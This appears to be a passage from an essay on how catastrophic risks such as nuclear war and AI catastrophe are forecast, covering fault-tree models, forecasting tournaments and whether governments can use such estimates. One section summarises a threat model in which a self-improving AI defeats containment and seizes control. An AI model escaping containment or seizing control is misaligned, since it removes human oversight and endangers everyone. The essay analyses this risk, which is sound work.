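De Neufville's colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute applied decomposition to nuclear war and AI. Their models are fault trees, which start from the disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. At an AND gate, all the causes below it must occur, while at an OR gate any one of them is enough.

The nuclear model builds on an earlier chain by the engineer Martin Hellman, for a war between Russia and the United States that grows out of something like the Cuban missile crisis. As Baum and colleagues describe it, Hellman estimated that events capable of starting such a crisis happen 0.06 times a year and that a third of them lead to one. For the last two steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, there was no record to use. He tried values from 10% to 50% for each:

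- Low: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02% a year, or about 2% over a century
- High: 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year, or about 39% over a century

This is close to the best case for decomposition because history informs half the steps, yet the annual estimates still differ by a factor of 25. Baum and colleagues think Hellman should also have used ranges for the first two steps, since they rest on just three historical events and there could easily have been one or five.

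Their own model has 14 scenarios. In six of them, a country chooses to strike first during a war or crisis, whether or not it meant things to escalate. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack, because of a false alarm, an accident or a terrorist bomb, for example. The total rate is:

(rate of threats × chance that one provokes a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that one provokes "retaliation")

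International tension tends to raise all four numbers together. If a crisis doubled each of them, the danger would be four times as great. A forecaster who estimates each number for an average year and then multiplies will miss much of the risk, because it is concentrated in years of high tension.

The paper lists 60 historical incidents but gives no probability of war. It says an estimate at that stage would take a lot of guesswork, yet concludes that trying to quantify the risk is not "doomed to hopeless guesswork". Both can be true only if historians can work out how close the incidents came to war, and historians disagree about that. In one account of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped the launch. In another, the crew never came close to launching it.

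Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had far less history to draw on. They modelled an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities and seizes control. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

1. Such self-improvement is possible.
2. People build an AI that can begin it.
3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
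4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The model includes several ways of building the first AI, from copying a human brain to entirely new designs, and a branch for anything the researchers hadn't thought of. Nobody knows what probability to give that branch. The model also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve an AI improving itself.

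In places, Barrett and Baum didn't know how the causes fit together. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build in beforehand, and mark the gate "AND/OR?" because one measure might be enough or all four might be necessary. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 6% when one working measure is enough and 94% when all four must work. More careful estimates for the individual measures would not remove that difference.

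Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the model, though they argue that someone should do so with care. So far, the model is useful for showing where safeguards could go and what people disagree about. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still finds analyses of catastrophic AI risk difficult to use directly for setting risk limits or choosing between safeguards. Bayesian networks, which record how the chance of each event depends on others, handle related failures better than fault trees do, but they need even more probabilities that nobody knows.

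### De Neufville grows more cautious

In a 2023 essay for Metaculus, "Forecasting Extraordinary Events", de Neufville recommended two approaches. One is to trace chains of events forward, much as you can tell that a car is about to hit you without knowing how often cars hit people. The other is to look for looser precedents. A nuclear war would probably escalate much as a conventional war does, and earlier inventions may be some guide to superintelligent AI. Looser comparisons provide weaker evidence about the probability, but he thought them better than none.

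His nuclear examples show how the first approach can succeed or fail. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the bomb's designers worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that the reaction would die out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium inside it would add to the explosion. Both did, and the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as expected. The designers made this mistake even though they were experts working with known physics. Someone tracing the path to an AI catastrophe also has to predict what companies and governments will do.

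Looser precedents can also mislead, even when there are many. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the chance of an attack fell in a regular way as the death toll rose. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover death tolls across about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight bend in the trend could make the answer a thousand times smaller. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously.

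De Neufville's essay concluded that any realistic forecast of an extraordinary event should be highly uncertain. By January 2025 he sounded even more doubtful. He told Policy Prompt that he could look at how often other technological breakthroughs had happened, and that it sometimes helps to try several reference classes. But for unprecedented things, he said, "maybe no one's good at doing that". He said he could use his reasoning, but that the best forecasters mostly haven't been doing that. This is a significant concession, because decomposition without base rates relies largely on such reasoning.

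### Should governments use the numbers at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against basing policy on estimates of AI extinction risk in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from political legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that they can't reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the three ways a forecaster could justify a probability works for extinction caused by AI.

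**Induction** needs a reference class of similar past events. They accept that past data can be more or less useful, as an excellent guide to coin tosses, a good one to car accidents and a weaker one to politics. But they think extinction caused by AI is too different from any of these cases. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

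**Deduction** needs a reliable theory, and one exists for asteroid impacts. Astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often large asteroids strike, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which gives no information about loss of control.

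**Subjective judgement** is the remaining method, and Narayanan and Kapoor call its results "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters' estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and the events are too rare for a track record to show whose to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting.

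They don't object to such forecasts in academic work or to companies using them. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Governments still have to set priorities, and Beard and colleagues argue that deciding which dangers deserve money, or whether reducing one risk is worth increasing another, requires some quantification. Scott Alexander has argued more generally for using rough numbers, which titotal illustrates with the population of Tanzania. Even someone who doesn't know the figure knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so even a poor guess adds something. titotal replies that the size of other countries limits how wrong a guess about Tanzania can be, whereas the chance of extinction could be almost any number, however small.

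Breaking a route to catastrophe into steps can supply part of the missing limit, because the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. In Hellman's model, the two steps with a historical record keep the chance of nuclear war by that route below about 2% a year, whatever probabilities you give the other two. Similarly, strong evidence that one necessary step towards an AI catastrophe is unlikely would rule out high estimates for that route. It wouldn't establish whether the true figure was 1% or one in a million, and it wouldn't cover routes that nobody had thought of. Still, a limit found this way rests on more than a feeling, and it doesn't fit easily into Narayanan and Kapoor's three categories.

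A reader commenting on their essay found a bigger gap. The reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, and would probably increase the risk, if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asked why a policy should be required to do good if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the second question by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it only settles which side prevails when the evidence is poor and does not reduce the danger.

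De Neufville defends rough estimates but doesn't say how loose a comparison can get before it does more harm than good, or what to do when two equally loose comparisons give different answers. Another reader pointed out that the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to define because it depends on what people do to prevent one. You can calculate the chance of an asteroid collision if nobody intervenes, but AI has no obvious baseline without safety work, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. A government that wants to know what a restriction would achieve needs at least two estimates, one with the restriction and one without, and the usual single figure for AI risk is neither.

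## Deciding whose estimate to trust and what to do with it

In the Future of Life Institute interview, de Neufville said that testing forecasts ten years ahead would take a long experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute began one in 2022. For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it asked 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks, for probabilities of events as far ahead as 2100. The organisers knew this would be difficult. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued that tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

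The tournament also tried something de Neufville had wished for. He wanted experts and superforecasters on the same team, perhaps using the Delphi technique, in which people write down their own estimates, share them and then revise. Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with an economist who helped to run the tournament, describes four stages:

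1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters worked with other superforecasters and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two kinds of forecaster had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants also voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and the winners got cash. These were the median forecasts at the end, where "catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years:

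| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The last row is the most informative. The two groups agree on asteroid strikes, which have a base rate, so it is hard to argue that experts exaggerate every small probability. They differ by a factor of eight on AI, which has no base rate.

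Four months of argument did little to close the gap. On extinction caused by AI, superforecasters started at 0.5% and AI experts at 6%. The difference in percentage points halved, but the ratio fell only from twelve to eight. Karger suspects that some of this change came from the news at the time. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, as people can when nothing will prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

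Some participants blamed the format. In the comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one doubted that written threads were suited to such complex subjects, and another recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. De Neufville had imagined sitting down to talk with epidemiologists, so the tournament tested only a weak version of his idea.

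A follow-up project gave 22 people a better chance to persuade one another. Some put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the others put it at about 0.1%. They each spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand one another well, but their estimates hardly changed. They also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might settle the disagreement, but they expected the best of these to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

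### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

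However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The choice of questions helped both rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. For questions like these, a government should probably start with the trend line and a group median, and it has little reason to pay for any one forecaster's opinion.

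Early accuracy did not show whose long-range estimates to believe, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. De Neufville told Perry that forecasters earn trust by slowly building a public record, as Nate Silver did. That works for elections, but so far a good record on short-range questions is almost no help in judging who is right about extinction.

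There are other hints about whom to trust, but they conflict. Participants who were better at predicting what other participants would say gave lower estimates of every risk, though that skill may have little to do with forecasting events. A commenter on the announcement noticed that some forecasters who had done well in Scott Alexander's prediction contests, including the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and picked by eye.

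The participants weren't a random sample either. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real, while some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks.

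### Why forecasters underestimated AI

The largest surprises concerned AI. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
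| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by a little under 4 to 1. The four results together would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same general improvement in AI contributed to all of them.

De Neufville gave Perry two rules of thumb that would have led a forecaster towards this mistake. The first is to expect the status quo to last, and the second is to expect delays, because projects take longer than planned even after you double the estimate. He applied the second to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose bold predictions about technology seemed to him about seven years too early. But he added that his scepticism might be "my own inability to handle exponential change".

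The rules can explain only part of the miss. Experts also gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance, and they presumably weren't all following a superforecaster's habits. "Expect the status quo" is ambiguous when something is growing. It can mean that AI will stay as good as it is, or that it will keep improving at the same rate. Karger's team read the participants' arguments and found that those less worried about AI tended to expect the gains from building larger systems to slow down, for example because of regulation or limits on data. They expected a trend to weaken, which fits poorly with de Neufville's advice to extend a clear one.

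The same caution was useful for climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Applying de Neufville's rules more strictly would have improved forecasts of climate technology but worsened forecasts of AI. He doesn't explain in the interview how to tell in advance which technologies call for more caution.

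That doesn't make the experts right about extinction, which would require AI to become very powerful and people to then fail to control it. Experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, which isn't an enormous difference. They differed much more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Exam scores and medals don't settle that disagreement, let alone one about how well governments would respond.

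Faster progress is still a reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates somewhat. When the organisers asked them to suppose that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk. But even a fivefold increase would only raise their 0.38% estimate to 1.9%. The sceptics in the follow-up project were also more concerned than their 0.1% estimate suggests, and much of their disagreement with the worried group was about timing. They saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or a collapse on a similar scale within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%.

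### How the question changes the answer

All these percentages may depend heavily on how people handle small numbers. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 2%, between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates. Researchers then showed the same people the odds of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

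The second answer isn't obviously better than the first. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only "very unlikely" both times. Karger tried the technique on Rodriguez during their interview, asking for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the real figure of about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because she had some idea how the risk from stings compares with the risk from lightning, which nobody has for the risk from AI.

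An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the risk estimates enormously. When Karger spoke in 2024, nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate low probabilities, at least for events with known frequencies. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work, and it doesn't seem to have published any since.

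### When an error of one point matters

Perry asked de Neufville how small the error on such forecasts could get, using the example of a 2% risk known to within one percentage point. De Neufville replied that Good Judgment can show whether its forecasters all say 2% or range from 0% to 4%. That shows how much they agree, but measuring their error would require many similar events, and he hoped there wouldn't be many. He thought the best way to reduce the error was to do more research into the risks themselves.

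Whether the missing point matters depends on what you could buy with the answer. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a safety measure would cut its annual probability by a tenth:

| Annual risk | Expected loss per year | Value of the measure per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 2% | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| 3% | $300 billion | $30 billion |

If a supposed 2% risk is really 1%, the error matters only for measures that cost between $10 billion and $20 billion a year. At any of these risks, a $5 billion measure is worth buying and a $40 billion one is not. In practice, the assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth may be less reliable than the risk estimate. If it cuts the risk by only a fiftieth, it is worth $4 billion at 2%, and nobody could learn that from a better forecast of the disaster.

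The errors for extinction are much larger. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, a measure that cuts the extinction risk from AI by a tenth would save 24 million lives in expectation at the experts' estimate of 3%, and 3 million at the superforecasters' 0.38%. The public's first answer, 2%, gives 16 million lives saved, while their second gives 27.

Karger advises running a calculation with both groups' numbers to see whether the decision changes. He cites Matt Clancy's study of whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers, in which the choice of forecast made a large difference. When that happens, Karger says, you should be less confident in the conclusion. He is also reluctant to settle on a figure between the two groups' estimates, because both could be wrong in the same direction.

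Someone who has to decide anyway might give each group an even chance of being right, which makes the average 1.7%. Even with only a one-in-four chance that the experts are right, the average is 1.0%, nearly three times the superforecasters' own estimate. In an expected-value calculation, the higher estimate contributes most of the total. The arithmetic is correct, but it lets anyone raise the result by giving a bigger number, which is dangerous if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that frightened people are more likely to become forecasters of AI risk. It seems safer to look first for measures that are worth taking even if the risk is 0.38%.

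De Neufville defended expected-value calculations but thought some of the uncertainty in them would never go away. A forecast of deaths by a certain date leaves out most of what a government would want to know about the world on that date, and the consequences of any decision go on indefinitely. He saw the calculations as approximations that are better than not thinking clearly.

### Planning for more than one future

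De Neufville complained that political leaders want to know what is going to happen so that they can plan for it. When a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, that means planning as if it won't. He wanted them to prepare for a range of outcomes, though he admitted this was more complicated than many of them would like.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the report under the researchers' direction. They note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. The report recommends triggers for rethinking a plan. For example, officials should revisit any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate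 more than half of AI research. Such triggers don't depend on the original forecast being right, so they are a sensible precaution when forecasters have already underestimated the pace of progress once.

This is consistent with de Neufville's warnings about detailed scenarios, because he is warning against treating a vivid story as a prediction. A planner can use the same story to test whether a plan would work. Somebody still has to choose which stories to prepare for, and that choice involves a rough judgement of probability even if nobody writes it down.

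### Why leaders ignore good forecasts

Better estimates alone wouldn't have prepared governments for COVID-19. De Neufville noted that it was almost exactly what infectious disease experts had been warning about. He thought the problem was that successful prevention has no visible result, so the money looks wasted and voters give no credit for avoiding a pandemic they never knew they might have had. Even when a disaster leads a country to build new institutions, people tend to forget why a generation later.

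If a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, a leader with a four-year term has a 92% chance of leaving office without one. If the annual chance is 1%, that rises to 96%. The higher risk doubles the expected harm to the country but barely affects the leader's own prospects, so a more accurate forecast does little to change the leader's incentives.

Forecasters inside government have had a similar problem. De Neufville said he would advise a president to set up a forecasting unit staffed by superforecasters. US intelligence agencies had already experimented with crowd forecasts, and Karger cites research by Michael Horowitz and colleagues on why the forecasts never became part of the agencies' regular reporting. One reason was bureaucracy, and another was that an analyst might look foolish after a bad forecast, while people might forget a good one. Decision-makers also wanted explanations,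 not just numbers.

De Neufville had come to much the same view. Clients often wanted to know how he had reached a figure such as 78%, and didn't care about the figure itself. He thought this was reasonable, because an explanation of what drives events can help someone decide what to do. Karger's example is an index of retail sales that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago uses in its discussions, partly because its economists can explain exactly how they build it.

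Explanations matter even more for rare disasters. De Neufville said that his record justifies his number on a forecasting platform, whereas academics writing a paper have to convince readers by argument. Nobody has a relevant record for an AI catastrophe, so readers can judge only the argument. The tournament gives reason not to expect too much from argument, since participants wrote millions of words of explanation, with prizes for the best, and few of them changed their minds. But a minister who reads the reasons can at least see that a forecast depends on, say, regulators acting quickly, and may know better than the forecaster whether they will.

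To show what difference a policy would make, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which ask for one forecast with the policy and one without. The answers can badly mislead, and mask mandates are a good example. Suppose a city faces either a severe wave of disease that would kill 1,000 people or a mild one that would kill 100, with equal probability. A mandate would cut deaths by 20% in both cases. The city will probably impose one if the wave is severe (80%) and probably won't if it is mild (20%). The correct conditional forecasts are:

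- With a mandate: 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 80 = 656 deaths
- Without a mandate: 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 deaths

Both forecasts are accurate, but the mandate is mostly a sign that the wave is severe. A reader could easily conclude instead that masks more than double the number of deaths. Forecasts about strict AI laws could mislead readers in the same way, because governments are more likely to pass such laws after something frightening has happened. The remedy is to hold the circumstances fixed. In a severe wave, the forecast is 800 deaths with a mandate and 1,000 without one.
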